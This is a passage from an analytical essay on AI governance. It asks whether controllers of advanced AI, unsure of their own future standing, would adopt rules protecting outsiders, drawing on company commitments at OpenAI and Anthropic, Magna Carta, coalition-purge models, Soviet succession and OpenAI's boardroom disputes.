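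Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is "more hopeful than not". It suggests combining several devices, and notes that a good enough deal can be worth making even if it may collapse. The thresholds above support some optimism, since two or three imperfect devices might together create the necessary 7.5% doubt. But they would do little to restrain someone who valued every unit equally, because the devices would then have to work half the time. Leaders may also find the devices too strange to adopt untested.

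### Promises by AI companies

Controllers within one country are subject to courts, at least for now, but courts may not enforce the promises that matter most. Forethought notes that in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet, and a neutral third party can't hold wealth that nobody has earned yet. AI companies have tried to solve this by making public commitments in advance.

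Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed one such commitment in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). AI companies would promise to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people harmed by that technology.

The proposal relies on companies not knowing in advance which of them will win. A company that thinks it has a 2% chance of such profits gives up only 1% of them on average by promising half, and it may gain goodwill immediately. After the breakthrough, the same promise costs the winner half of an enormous fortune, and its directors have a strong reason to avoid paying, for example by moving the profits to an affiliate that never signed. A court could stop them if the clause were a properly drafted contract and the company were still weaker than the state.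 O'Keefe and colleagues do not present the clause as foolproof.

OpenAI made a comparable promise and later withdrew it. In 2019 the company, then controlled by a nonprofit, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. If an investor's stake had grown a thousandfold, the nonprofit would have received 90% of it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The new company has ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares and a right to more if the company's value rose steeply.

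Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Investors had also made some of their funding conditional on a new structure. Critics, including former employees, argued in an open letter that the old structure existed to stop investors' interests from overriding the public's. Both accounts fit the commitment problem. The cap cost investors almost nothing while returns of more than 100 times their investment seemed unrealistic, and OpenAI removed it when such returns became imaginable.

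OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company, but reversed course in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities there. They allowed the restructuring on conditions, including that directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. No comparable authority enforces a well-known promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first and to help it instead. The restructuring did not change the charter's wording, but OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

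Anthropic's case is about safety rather than money. In 2023 it published a policy of matching its safeguards to its models' capabilities, and of pausing if it could not. It later described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause and turned its strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not commit to following them alone.

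Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation had not yet arisen. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".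 The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he heard them sing. Commitments are useful because they bind people in the same way, even after those people have come to want something else.

The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some have concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless. The governance researchers Williams and Freund are more forgiving in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They note that the old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but the next version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer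 an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Still, they fault the company for letting people believe the commitment was binding, and they worry that competitors will weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic changed its policy before anyone had won the AI race, so the change is not an example of a winner breaking a bargain. Anthropic was under pressure from competitors who had promised nothing in return. It kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the more demanding obligations that lay ahead. This still suggests that a voluntary promise is least reliable when it is about to become burdensome.

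The new policy contains a promise for a company that is winning. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. This design is sensible because a leader can slow down with less risk of being overtaken. But Anthropic judges whether it is ahead, and its board can rewrite the policy after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic had issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. Outsiders would have much more reason to rely on the promise if someone else could order the delay.

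## The case that the rules would protect only insiders

Controllers may not know which of them will be in charge in ten years, yet feel sure that none of them will become an ordinary citizen. The rules they write would then be fair among controllers but could be harsh to everyone else. The six controllers in the earlier example might give each member one vote, require four votes for any dangerous order and promise a hearing before any expulsion. These rules would not stop them from using AI to spy on the rest of the population.

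In *Week 13*, a set of lecture notes on constitutions, Bryan Caplan argues that most real constitutions are partial in this way. He asks who could reasonably have expected to gain from each provision when it was written. If Buchanan were right that people write constitutions behind a real veil, the answer would usually be nearly everyone, but Caplan usually finds an identifiable group. Equal representation in the United States Senate favours small states. Another provision kept the slave trade legal until 1808. The three-fifths compromise counted each enslaved person as three-fifths of a free person when allocating House seats to the states. Enslaved people could not vote, so the extra seats gave Southern whites more influence. Caplan concludes that most constitutional rules make existing political advantages permanent.

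He adds that such rules reassure today's winners that they will keep getting their way even if conditions turn against them. Entrenchment is therefore also a response to uncertainty. A citizen of Delaware in 1787 could foresee that Delaware would be small, but not which issues would divide the country. People who know which group they belong to, but not what will happen to it, have a selfish reason to protect that group but no one else.

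### Who gained from Magna Carta

On Econlib in 2010, Caplan proposed a test of his view. He had never read Magna Carta, the charter that rebellious barons forced King John of England to accept in 1215, so he could check whether his theory or Buchanan's better predicted its contents.

Many of Magna Carta's clauses favoured the barons. Clause 2 set a £100 limit on what a baron's heir had to pay the king. Clauses 12 and 14 required the king to consult bishops, barons and others who held land directly from him before he levied two of his main taxes. Clause 52 returned lands and castles the king had taken unlawfully, and clause 61 let a committee of 25 barons seize his castles if he broke the charter.

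Other clauses protected all free men. The most famous is clause 39, which forbade the king to imprison a free man or take his property except by the judgment of his equals or the law of the land. But a large part of the population were villeins, who were not free. According to the Magna Carta Project, which publishes the text with commentary by historians, only clause 20 protected them. Under this clause, a villein could not lose his growing crops to a fine. Even here, the drafters were mainly protecting the villeins' lords, who would lose money if their workers were ruined.

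Magna Carta left some groups worse off. Clause 10 stopped Jewish lenders from charging interest on a dead man's debt while his heir was under age. Clause 54 barred arrests on a woman's accusation of murder unless the victim was her husband. Clause 50 named relatives of Gerard d'Athée, whose family had served the king, and permanently barred them from local office.

Caplan concedes on Econlib that a few clauses of Magna Carta fit Buchanan's view. For example, almost everyone could expect to gain from clause 41, which let merchants travel and trade freely. Clause 40, in which the king promised not to sell, deny or delay justice to anyone, seems to fit too. But Caplan concludes that the charter was mostly an attempt to shift power permanently from the king to the nobles who had just beaten him.

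Magna Carta's clauses on inheritance are the most relevant to those who control AI. No baron knew whether he would die while his children were young, leaving them to a guardian who might strip the estate. Clauses 3 to 5 let such children inherit without the usual payment and forbade guardians to ruin the land. As Caplan says on Econlib, this looks like insurance, but it covered only the heirs of earls, barons and knights. The barons did not know what would happen to their families, but they knew their families' rank, so this natural veil of ignorance led them to protect their own class.

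One reader objected that Magna Carta is a poor test, because the barons coerced the king and nobody else had a say. This is a fair defence of Buchanan, who assumed that everyone must consent. But it makes the charter a better guide to AI, since outsiders have no veto over the controllers either. Another reader pointed out that rules benefiting everyone except the king would benefit almost everyone. Caplan replied on Econlib that many people might expect to belong to the king's faction. A more serious problem for the second reader's argument is that the villeins gained very little.

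The barons did extend Magna Carta's protections to some people outside their own class. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* (Leeson and Suarez, 2016) explains this by arguing that a king will keep his promises only if he expects enough groups to rebel together when he breaks them, so a charter has to benefit every group whose help a rebellion would need. In 1215 these were the barons, the clergy, the knights and the towns. London had opened its gates to the rebels that May, and in return it got confirmation of its liberties, freer trade and the removal of fish traps that obstructed boats on the Thames. Clause 60 required lords to treat their own men by the same rules, but it included no means of enforcement. The Magna Carta Project thinks pressure from the knights probably left the barons little choice about including the clause.

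England's Jews were too few to matter in a rebellion. King John confirmed a charter in 1201 that let them own property and move freely around the kingdom, but Edward I expelled them in 1290. Leeson and Suarez report that barons had asked for the expulsion in return for agreeing to a new tax.

Outsiders therefore gained roughly in proportion to how useful they were. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, its controllers would not need outsiders' help to enforce rules against one another, so they would not have the barons' main reason for including outsiders.

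Clauses 39 and 40 of Magna Carta are still law, and clause 39 came to protect ordinary people as serfdom died out. Rules for insiders can therefore spread if more people become insiders. But that spread took centuries, and a small group that controlled AI would have little need to admit new members.

### People and animals with nothing to bargain with

In its argument for early deals, Forethought says that both sides gain and "nobody else is hurt". But in its main example, the United States and China divide all 10,000 units, so the rest of the world gets nothing whether they compete or share.

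A deal between controllers could also make outsiders worse off. Rivals who are still competing need allies, but once they have settled their differences, they have less reason to offer anyone concessions in return for support. London got its concessions while the king and the barons were fighting. A commenter on Forethought's forum post says one advantage of a joint American and Chinese AI is that it would present a united front to any alien civilisation, but weaker countries on Earth would face the same united front.

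Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, notes that the outcome of any bargain depends on how much power each party has and on what happens if they fail to agree. Those who can neither offer nor threaten anything get nothing unless one of the bargainers cares about them. Animals are always in this position, and *digital beings* (AI systems whose welfare matters) might be too. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that self-interested people might create digital servants with bad lives if it benefited them.

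Even a few bargainers who care about the welfare of digital beings could help them a great deal. If treating these beings well requires little sacrifice, that minority could offer the majority something in return for doing so. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, similarly suggests that people who want to reduce suffering could gain by trading with others who have different aims. But at least one of the bargainers must care. If one person in 20 cares enough about animals to bargain for them, a group of six chosen at random has only about a 26% chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 would almost certainly include one.

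Bargaining can even give people a reason to harm the powerless. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources.

Controllers might be generous to outsiders because they would be so rich. If they became millions of times richer than they are today, they might run out of things to buy for themselves, so even a weak wish to help others could lead them to give away a lot of money. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, only around 6% of what their wealth could earn. Some selfish wishes, such as owning more than a rival, may never be satisfied. Even 6% of an enormous fortune could transform outsiders' lives, but a controller could stop giving at any time.

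### What an expelled controller would want

Controllers can also become outsiders, so those whose colleagues might purge them have a selfish reason to care how the group treats ordinary people.

Suppose that each controller holds 1,000 units and an outsider holds 1. A guarantee would lift every outsider to 10 units, at a cost to each controller of 10% of their holdings. With logarithmic value, the guarantee lowers a controller's value from 3 to about 2.954 and raises an outsider's from 0 to 1. If p is the controller's chance of expulsion, the guarantee is worth having when

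p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.046

Even a controller who cares nothing for outsiders should therefore vote to make them ten times richer once the controller's own chance of expulsion exceeds about 4.4%.

But the calculation assumes that an expelled controller loses everything. Suppose a controller has a 30% chance of losing their position, but only a 10% chance of becoming as poor and unprotected as an ordinary outsider if they do. Their chance of needing the guarantee is then 3%, so they vote against it.

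The result depends even more on how much controllers dislike risk. If the value they place on power grows with its square root, which may describe ambitious people better, the chance of expulsion would have to exceed 43% for protecting outsiders to be in their interest. If the value grows in proportion to power, the chance would have to exceed 92%. Fear of expulsion is therefore a strong reason to protect outsiders only for controllers who fear ruin far more than they want extra power.

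### Protecting only former members

Controllers could also insure themselves without helping anybody else. They could promise expelled members a pension, immunity from prosecution or a safe home abroad, much as Soviet leaders after Stalin usually let defeated colleagues retire.

Suppose each controller pays 10 units, or 1% of their holdings, into a fund that guarantees 10 units to any member who is expelled. This protects an expelled member as well as the guarantee for all outsiders would, at a tenth of the cost. A controller should join once their chance of expulsion exceeds about 0.4% with logarithmic value, or about 7% with square-root value. A controller with square-root value and a 20% chance of expulsion would therefore join the fund and vote against helping outsiders.

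If the two protections are equally reliable, a selfish controller always prefers the fund. The wider guarantee is better for them only if it is sufficiently more likely to survive until they need it. With logarithmic value, the difference must be at least:

| Chance of expulsion | How much more likely the wider guarantee must be to hold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 79 percentage points |
| 10% | 37 percentage points |
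| 20% | 17 percentage points |
| 30% | 10 percentage points |

For example, a controller with a 30% chance of expulsion should choose a wider guarantee that is 90% likely to hold over a fund that is 75% likely to pay. With a 10% chance of expulsion, the same controller should choose the fund.

The fund is least reliable when a victorious faction can decide who counts as a member. The faction might claim that an expelled executive was never properly appointed, or had given up membership by some act of disloyalty. The fund must exclude anyone who tried to seize power, to avoid rewarding attackers, but the winners can use that rule to exclude people they have expelled by accusing them of plotting.

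Something similar happened to clause 21 of Magna Carta, which said that earls and barons could be fined only by their equals. Senior officials of the exchequer, the king's finance department, also had the title of baron. The Magna Carta Project explains that during the thirteenth century people came to accept these officials as the equals of earls and barons, so the king kept control of the fines. The earls and barons therefore lost most of the benefit of the clause, although they formally kept the privilege.

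A rule that covers every person leaves less room for this, because it protects victims whether or not they were ever members. It also gives more people a reason to resist when someone breaks it. If the winners cancel one rival's pension, only a few other insiders have anything to lose, and they may be too frightened to object, whereas abolishing a court that everyone uses takes protection away from millions of people.

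Those millions matter to a selfish controller only if they can resist. Leeson and Suarez's account of Magna Carta relies on groups that could rebel. The 1215 charter protected all the groups that mattered, but it still collapsed within three months because important clauses were vague and the king gained almost nothing from keeping it. If AI leaves outsiders unable to resist, a court for everyone will cost more than a pension for insiders and may be no more secure.

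The fund also fails if the whole group loses power. A government that seized an AI company might refuse to honour the executives' promises to one another, and a foreign conqueror almost certainly would. Executives who feared this could seek a separate promise from the government, or move money abroad, before they supported rules for everybody.

### What would have to be uncertain

Self-interest will lead controllers to adopt rules that cover everyone only if they doubt that they will stay in the controlling group, think that a fall could leave them without the money and friends that protect them now, and can't predict which kind of outsider they would become. An executive who fears only the company's board can ask for protection for former executives. But if the executive also fears the next president, a rival company and a successor with unknown grudges, they can't be sure whether the winners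 will persecute people for their party, nationality or past employer. A rule that protects everyone may then be the only one the executive can trust to include them.

Even then, "everyone" might mean only the citizens of one country. An American official who might lose power at home has a selfish reason to protect ordinary Americans, but almost no chance of becoming a farmer in Nigeria. To want rules that also applied abroad, the official would need to fear exile or foreign control of the United States. Uncertainty about losing power could not protect animals, because no controller expects to become an animal.

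## How often winning coalitions turn on their own members

People who control advanced AI may have more to fear from one another than from outsiders. That fear may be strong enough to make them want rules that protect everybody, depending on how often ruling groups expel their own members and what happens to those expelled.

### Why some groups hold together

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled purges in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling coalition has a fixed amount of power, from sources such as troops, money or votes. Any members who together hold more than half of the coalition's power can expel the rest for good, and nobody can make a binding promise not to expel more members later. Members want above all to stay in the coalition, but they also prefer weaker partners, because that gives them a larger share.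 They therefore help to expel a colleague only if they expect to survive any later purges.

Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could expel the third. But the stronger member of any pair would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel the weaker one. The weaker member therefore refuses to join, so the three stay together.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, nobody can safely side with the newcomer, who would dominate any smaller group. Even in a group with the members whose powers are 4 and 5, the newcomer would hold 10 of 19 units. The other three hold 12 of the 22 units and know they will stay together afterwards, so they expel the newcomer, who is the strongest member.

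The remaining three members are safe only while none of them has more power than the other two combined. If AI raises the power of the member with 5 units to 8, perhaps because that member runs the group's best model, that member can rule alone, since the other two have only 7 units between them.

If AI raises the 5 to 8 before the group has expelled anyone, the outcome changes and the 4 loses everything. The 3 and the 4 no longer risk siding with the 8 against the 10. Instead, the 3, the 8 and the 10 expel the 4. These three then hold together because, as before, if any two expelled the third, the weaker of the two would be exposed to the stronger. The 8 and the 10 could have kept the 4 and expelled the 3, but they prefer the weaker partner.

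A dominant member can sometimes survive by giving up power. In the original group of four, if the member with power 10 drops to 4.5, the member with power 5 becomes the strongest and the others expel that member instead. This gives a very powerful controller a selfish reason to accept limits, as long as colleagues can see that the sacrifice is real and permanent.

The model implies that the six controllers in the earlier example would not all be safe. If they have nearly equal power, some group of three will hold slightly more than half of it, and those three can expel the others and then stay together. Adding a seventh member of similar strength would make everyone safe. An expulsion would then need at least four people, and in any surviving group of four, five or six, some three could expel the rest. The members likely to be expelled next would therefore refuse to join the first expulsion.

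Making expulsion harder can also backfire. Suppose the members with 3, 4 and 5 units of power adopt a rule that expulsion takes more than 58% of the group's power. The 3 and the 4 together hold 58.3%, so they can still expel the 5. Afterwards the 4 would hold only 57% of the remaining power, too little to expel the 3, so the rule makes it safe for the 3 to join in expelling the 5. All three are secure only if expulsion takes more than 75%, because no pair holds more than that. Controllers who wanted protection from purges would therefore need a very high threshold, and a lower one could leave them less secure than having no such rule.

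In the model, everyone knows how powerful everyone else is. In practice, people often have to guess, and AI could make guessing harder because a controller may not know what a colleague's systems can do. A controller who cannot tell whether a colleague's power is 5 or 8 does not know whether the group is stable.

### How leaders fall, and how they escape

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders removed 205 of them, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died in office or left according to the rules, so the 68% figure does not apply to all dictators.

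Newer figures also support this, although the totals depend on what researchers count as a coup. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* cites one dataset in which coups removed 245 leaders between 1950 and 2024. In another, coups account for more than half of about 145 irregular departures between 1945 and 2015.

The threat of a coup also protects the people around a leader. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that a dictator shares power only while the dictator's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. A dictator can cheat them by keeping more than the agreed share, or by hiding how much there is to share. Since the allies can punish cheating only by rebelling, which is risky, both sides gain from institutions that make cheating easier to detect. For AI controllers, a log of every large task the system carries out could do this, even if no outsider saw it.

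A leader who takes power from allies undetected for long enough may no longer have to share it. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* distinguishes contested dictatorships, where allies can still remove the leader, from established ones, where they no longer can. The leader moves from the first to the second in small steps, such as appointing a friend or taking over a budget. Allies can't be sure whether any one step is a grab for power, and a mistaken rebellion could ruin them, so they often let it pass. Each step makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed.

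In the example with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest member has to pass 7 to rule alone. At 5% growth a month, that would take seven months. Soviet general secretaries needed years to place their supporters across a huge country. An executive who quietly moves computing power to a private project might need much less time, and colleagues who review access once a year could easily miss it.

### When leaders purge

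But most purges are not secret. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, points out that Saddam Hussein announced the names of suspect officers in front of their colleagues, and that Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. Secrecy therefore can't explain why nobody fought back.

Sudduth's answer is that leaders purge when their rivals are temporarily weak. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed today, p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if the leader did nothing, and c the severity of the purge. The purge cuts the later chance to p₂ / (1 + c). Rivals put up with it as long as

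p₂ / (1 + c) ≥ p₁

For example, suppose a rebellion by officers has a 10% chance of success today, and they expect a 40% chance next year. The leader can purge officers until next year's chance is also down to 10%, and those who remain will still gain nothing by rebelling now rather than waiting. If they instead had a 40% chance today and expected 20% next year, they would want to rebel immediately even without a purge, and the leader would do better to leave them alone or buy them off.

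On this account, a frightened leader is less likely to purge than a secure one. Leaders are especially secure just after a coup brings them to power, because everyone has seen that enough armed men support them. Sudduth tested this with data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. The leaders purged the armed forces or security services in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%. Compared with other leaders, those who had taken power in a coup were less likely to fall to another coup during roughly their first three years and more likely to purge during roughly their first six.

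These leaders also purged people who had no ties to the previous government. Leaving out purges of people with such ties only reduces the count from 320 leader-years to 303. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them later attempted a coup, and Nimeiry's side executed him after it failed. Leaders who had carried out more purges were also more likely to carry out another.

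Nobody can observe the risk of a coup directly, so Sudduth estimated it from things such as a country's economy and military budget. Leaders have to estimate it too, and some get it wrong. In 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army seized the main state buildings within 17 hours and arrested Sharif. Other research has found that purges make coups more likely, while elected legislatures that bring rivals into the regime make coups less likely. This is compatible with Sudduth's findings if leaders choose good moments to purge but create lasting enemies by doing so.

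Founding members seem to be especially at risk. *To Purge or Not to Purge* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) finds that dictators are more likely to purge the first generation of a regime's elite, whose members bargained for their positions from strength and have useful connections with one another. Later recruits owe more to the leader. Co-founders and early allies may therefore have the most reason of any AI controllers to fear a purge, and they also have the most influence over the first set of rules.

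A purge every ten years or so is not always enough to make a selfish member support an independent court. Suppose a group of ten controllers has a 10% chance of a purge each year, and each purge removes one member. Each member then has about a 10% chance of being expelled within ten years. The break-even point in the earlier example of the court was about 14%, so a selfish member would vote against the court. If each purge removed two members, the chance of expulsion would be about 18%, and the same member would vote for the court. But if the court had only an even chance of surviving until the member needed it, the break-even point would rise to 25%, and the member would again vote against it.

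AI could make purges more common by making able colleagues easier to replace. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, covers the tendency of dictators to put loyal people in jobs that require competent ones. Rulers who do this are safer, but they get worse generals and worse economic policy. If AI could supply the competence, a leader could expel an able but ambitious colleague and lose very little.

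### The Soviet leadership before and after 1953

In the summer of 1924, the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, had seven full members. Joseph Stalin first joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky. He then joined Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov and Mikhail Tomsky against Zinoviev and Kamenev and, after defeating them, turned on his new allies. By the end of 1940, Stalin was the only one of the seven still alive. Four had been executed after trials in his courts, Tomsky had killed himself after coming under suspicion, and a Soviet agent had murdered Trotsky in Mexico.

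According to the ruling-coalition model, Stalin's partners should have refused to help him, since each victory left them weaker relative to him. They seem to have misjudged his strength. *And Then There Was One!* (Svolik, 2012) describes how Stalin began as a fairly obscure figure among more famous revolutionaries and gradually took personal control of the main institutions. As general secretary he had a large say in appointments, and his colleagues were slow to see how much power that gave him.

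To prevent hasty expulsions, the Bolshevik party required from 1921 a two-thirds vote to remove someone from its Central Committee, taken at a joint meeting with the party's disciplinary body. This did not save Trotsky and Zinoviev in October 1927, because Stalin's supporters dominated both bodies by then, and a voting rule can't protect a minority from someone who can choose the voters. The purges later reached far beyond Stalin's rivals. Nikita Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the 1934 Central Committee.

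By the time Stalin died in March 1953, his successors had all lived in fear of arrest. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police, was best placed to bring that fear back. Before he could, the others arrested him at a meeting in June, with the army's help, and had him shot in December.

Soviet leaders treated later losers much more leniently. In June 1957, most of the Presidium (the renamed Politburo) tried to remove Khrushchev as party leader. He insisted that only the Central Committee could do that, and military aircraft brought its members to Moscow, where they supported him. He then sent Vyacheslav Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador, Georgy Malenkov to run a power station in Kazakhstan, and Lazar Kaganovich to run a potash works in the Urals. Four months later he dismissed Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the defence minister who had helped to save him. When Leonid Brezhnev and others removed Khrushchev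 himself in 1964, they gave him a pension and a country house, and he died of natural causes in 1971.

Purges therefore continued after Stalin, and winners still discarded useful allies such as Zhukov, but the punishments became milder. Fear of a return to Stalin's methods probably explains much of this change. In 1953 the new leaders abolished the special boards that had let the police sentence people without a trial, and in 1954 they put the political police under closer party supervision. No leader could easily have had a colleague shot without the others' consent. Sparing losers also made it easier to keep sparing them, because a leader who expects to survive defeat has less reason to fight to the death.

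The practice lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 38 years after the leaders had Beria shot. A written rule that threatened officials' jobs lasted only about five years. In 1961 Khrushchev had the party require that at least a quarter of the Central Committee and Presidium change at each regular election. The party scrapped the requirement in 1966, less than two years after he lost power. After Mao's death, China's leaders had a similar understanding that nobody would prosecute a former member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top ruling body. It held for about three decades, until a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang to life in prison in 2015.

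These cases give some support to the natural veil. Rulers who feared one another restrained themselves for decades without an outside court to enforce it. But in both countries the restraint depended on several leaders being strong enough to resist a colleague who wanted to end it, as Boix and Svolik's argument would suggest. Xi Jinping was already much more dominant than his immediate predecessors when the Chinese understanding collapsed.

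Soviet outsiders also gained, because the mass terror ended and the government released huge numbers of prisoners. The police methods that could destroy a member of the Presidium could destroy anyone, so leaders who wanted to be safe had to restrict those methods for everybody. But ordinary people still did not get free elections or the right to criticise the party, and soldiers fired on striking workers in Novocherkassk in 1962. People who control AI might not have to give outsiders even this much protection, because they could instruct a surveillance system to monitor everyone except a short list of people.

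### The dispute among OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders worried early on that one of them might end up with too much power. In 2017 they were negotiating over a new for-profit company and who would run it. Elon Musk, who had provided much of the money, wanted control, at least at first. That September, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk and Sam Altman an email that later became public through Musk's lawsuit.

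Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though he had said he did not want it. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of rival DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship. Sutskever and Brockman shared this fear, so they thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI fitted in with his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. The talks failed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

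The email is a rare record of people at an AI company reasoning much as a natural veil would lead them to. None of the founders knew who would end up in control, and two of them, Sutskever and Brockman, objected to any arrangement that would let one person rule. But the two were also bargaining over their own positions, and their objection did not lead to an agreed rule. The nonprofit stayed in charge because the founders could not agree on a replacement.

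The next struggle came in November 2023, when four of the six members of OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and remove him from the board. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered the move for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The departure of three directors earlier in 2023 gave Altman's critics that opportunity. Sudduth describes dictators moving against their colleagues at similar moments, although at OpenAI the colleagues moved against the leader.

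The four directors had enough votes to remove Altman but not enough power to keep him out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Sutskever himself signed their letter and said he regretted his part. Altman was chief executive again within five days. Of the four directors, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also announced a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline, neither of which would stop a future board or chief executive from trying again.

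In 2024, Musk sued to reverse his own defeat, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves at the expense of a charity. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. In May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

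Musk said he would appeal, and complained that the court had ruled only on a "calendar technicality". He is right that the court did not decide whether the founders had betrayed the charity. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. But an appeal may be difficult. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports the judge as saying that there was substantial evidence for the jury's finding on timing, which is a question of fact. For other controllers, the case is a warning that a defeated insider who has the right to sue may go to court too late for it to help.

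### How far company disputes resemble purges

Political scientists disagree about what counts as a purge, even in dictatorships. Baturo and Olar complain that researchers often lump purges together with reshuffles, and that it is not always clear whether a new post is a reward or a punishment. Nobody at OpenAI has suffered anything like Stalin's purges of 1937. Musk started a competing AI company, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded another. Both men kept their freedom and their fortunes, and investors were eager to back them.

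An executive who expects to do well after being dismissed has less reason to vote for the independent court. Suppose that a dismissed executive would score 70 without the court and 75 with it, while one who stays on top would still lose 10 under the court. The executive should then vote for the court only if the chance of dismissal is above two-thirds. Frequent boardroom fights are therefore weak evidence that AI executives are behind a natural veil, because losing a fight has so far done them little harm.

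The disputes resemble purges in who takes part and how alliances shift. Founders turned on founders, Sutskever opposed Musk in 2017 and Altman in 2023, and people who won a vote could still lose the struggle. The main difference is that the losers could leave and compete, protected by courts and police that neither side controlled. That protection would weaken if one company gained a decisive strategic advantage and enough influence over the state to take a loser's fortune.

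AI could also change who wins. Altman returned in 2023 because OpenAI could not function without the employees who supported him. If AI systems did most of the company's work, a threat by 700 people to resign would matter much less, and the outcome would depend on who could give the systems orders. The board could enforce a dismissal if it held the passwords, but it might be unable to dismiss anyone if the chief executive held them.

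## What controllers can know about their successors

Even a controller who survives every purge will eventually have to hand over power, and the handover can cause trouble long before it happens. Supporters stay loyal partly because they expect future rewards, which an ageing leader without an heir cannot promise. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) calls this the coordination problem. If the supporters can't agree on who comes next, each has to prepare for a fight. Some may strike early, hoping that the others will support whoever moves first.

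A ruler who names an heir settles the question of succession but also creates a rival. The political scientist John Herz described this crown-prince problem in 1952. The heir takes over as soon as the ruler is gone, and the position brings allies and resources that could help remove the ruler sooner. In 1969 the Chinese Communist Party's constitution named Lin Biao as Mao Zedong's successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, accused of plotting a coup. Mao's last choice, Hua Guofeng, arrested four rival leaders within a month of Mao's death in 1976 but lost power to Deng Xiaoping a few years later.

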